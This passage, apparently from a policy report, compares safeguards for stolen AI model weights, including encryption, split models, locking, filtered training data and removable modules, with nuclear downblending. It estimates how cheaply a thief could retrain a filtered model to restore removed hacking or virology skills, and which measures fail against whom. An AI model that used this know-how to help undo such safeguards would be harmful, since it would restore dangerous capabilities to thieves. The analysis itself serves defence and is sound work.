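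The owner again has to protect a withheld part, here the modules, because a thief who copies them along with the main file gets everything. The main file alone gives the thief something like a filtered model. The modules are small, so the owner could keep them on a few closely guarded machines. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that more would restore some of the missing ability.

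### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removal

Hacking skills are harder to remove from a model than knowledge of virology because they overlap so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

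The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent, so a hacker could use that model instead.

However, the case is not a clean test of filtering. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably retained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. Filtering from the start might have achieved more, but it would have required retraining a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even then, a model that writes and debugs software well could probably work out a good deal about how to attack it.

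This result fits a suggestion by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking seems to fall somewhere in between, since it needs some specialised facts but also a broad skill that the owner wants the model to keep.

### Retraining compared with re-enrichment

Filtering and downblending both take away something a thief would have to put back, so we can compare how much work it takes to undo them. The uranium figures below are shares of the work needed to enrich natural uranium to 93 percent. The AI figures are shares of the tokens used in the original training.

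| What the thief starts with | Work needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Uranium at 4.5 percent | 31 percent |
| Uranium at 20 percent | 10 percent |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model, filtered | More than 0.06 percent |
| 1-billion-parameter model, filtered with suppression | 0.01 percent |
| 1-billion-parameter model, filtered | 0.0005 percent |

The comparison is rough, because enrichment restores the whole material while retraining restores only one subject. But the filter removed about a fifth of the training text, and retraining the suppressed model takes only about 0.05 percent of even that amount. The figure for the 6.9-billion-parameter model is unknown because the attack ended before the model had fully recovered.

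The equipment differs even more than the amount of work, because someone who can run a stolen model already has some of the chips needed to retrain it. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $23,000 on a trillion-parameter model. Many criminal groups could afford that, so most of the protection would have to come from their lack of suitable data and expertise.

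The scarcity of experts also protects model weights less than it protects nuclear material, because one skilled person who repairs a stolen model can give copies to people who couldn't have repaired it themselves.

### Five questions for each method

| Method | Does it travel with the file? | Can a thief undo it? | Whom does it stop? | For how long? | Does the owner keep the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
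| Encrypted weights | Yes | Only with the key, but then at once | Anyone who gets the file alone | Until the key leaks, or permanently if the owner destroys it first | Yes, with some loss of speed |
| Split model | Yes, if the thief gets only one part | Yes, with the missing part, or a substitute if that part is small | Thieves who can reach only one place | Until the other part leaks or somebody replaces it | Yes, with extra hardware |
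| Soft locking | Yes | Often, with the right chips or further training | Casual users | Probably no longer than it takes to fine-tune the model | Yes, on approved chips |
| Hard locking, including LLA | Yes | With difficulty, if the key is strong | Small groups without an approved chip | Unknown for the largest models | Yes, on approved chips |
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes, by teaching the subject again or supplying it in the prompt | People without good data or expertise, and only for the removed subject | Until somebody shares a retrained copy | Not for the removed subject |
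| Removable modules | Yes, if the thief gets only the main file | Yes, with the module or by retraining | The same people as filtering | Until the module leaks or somebody shares a retrained copy | Yes |
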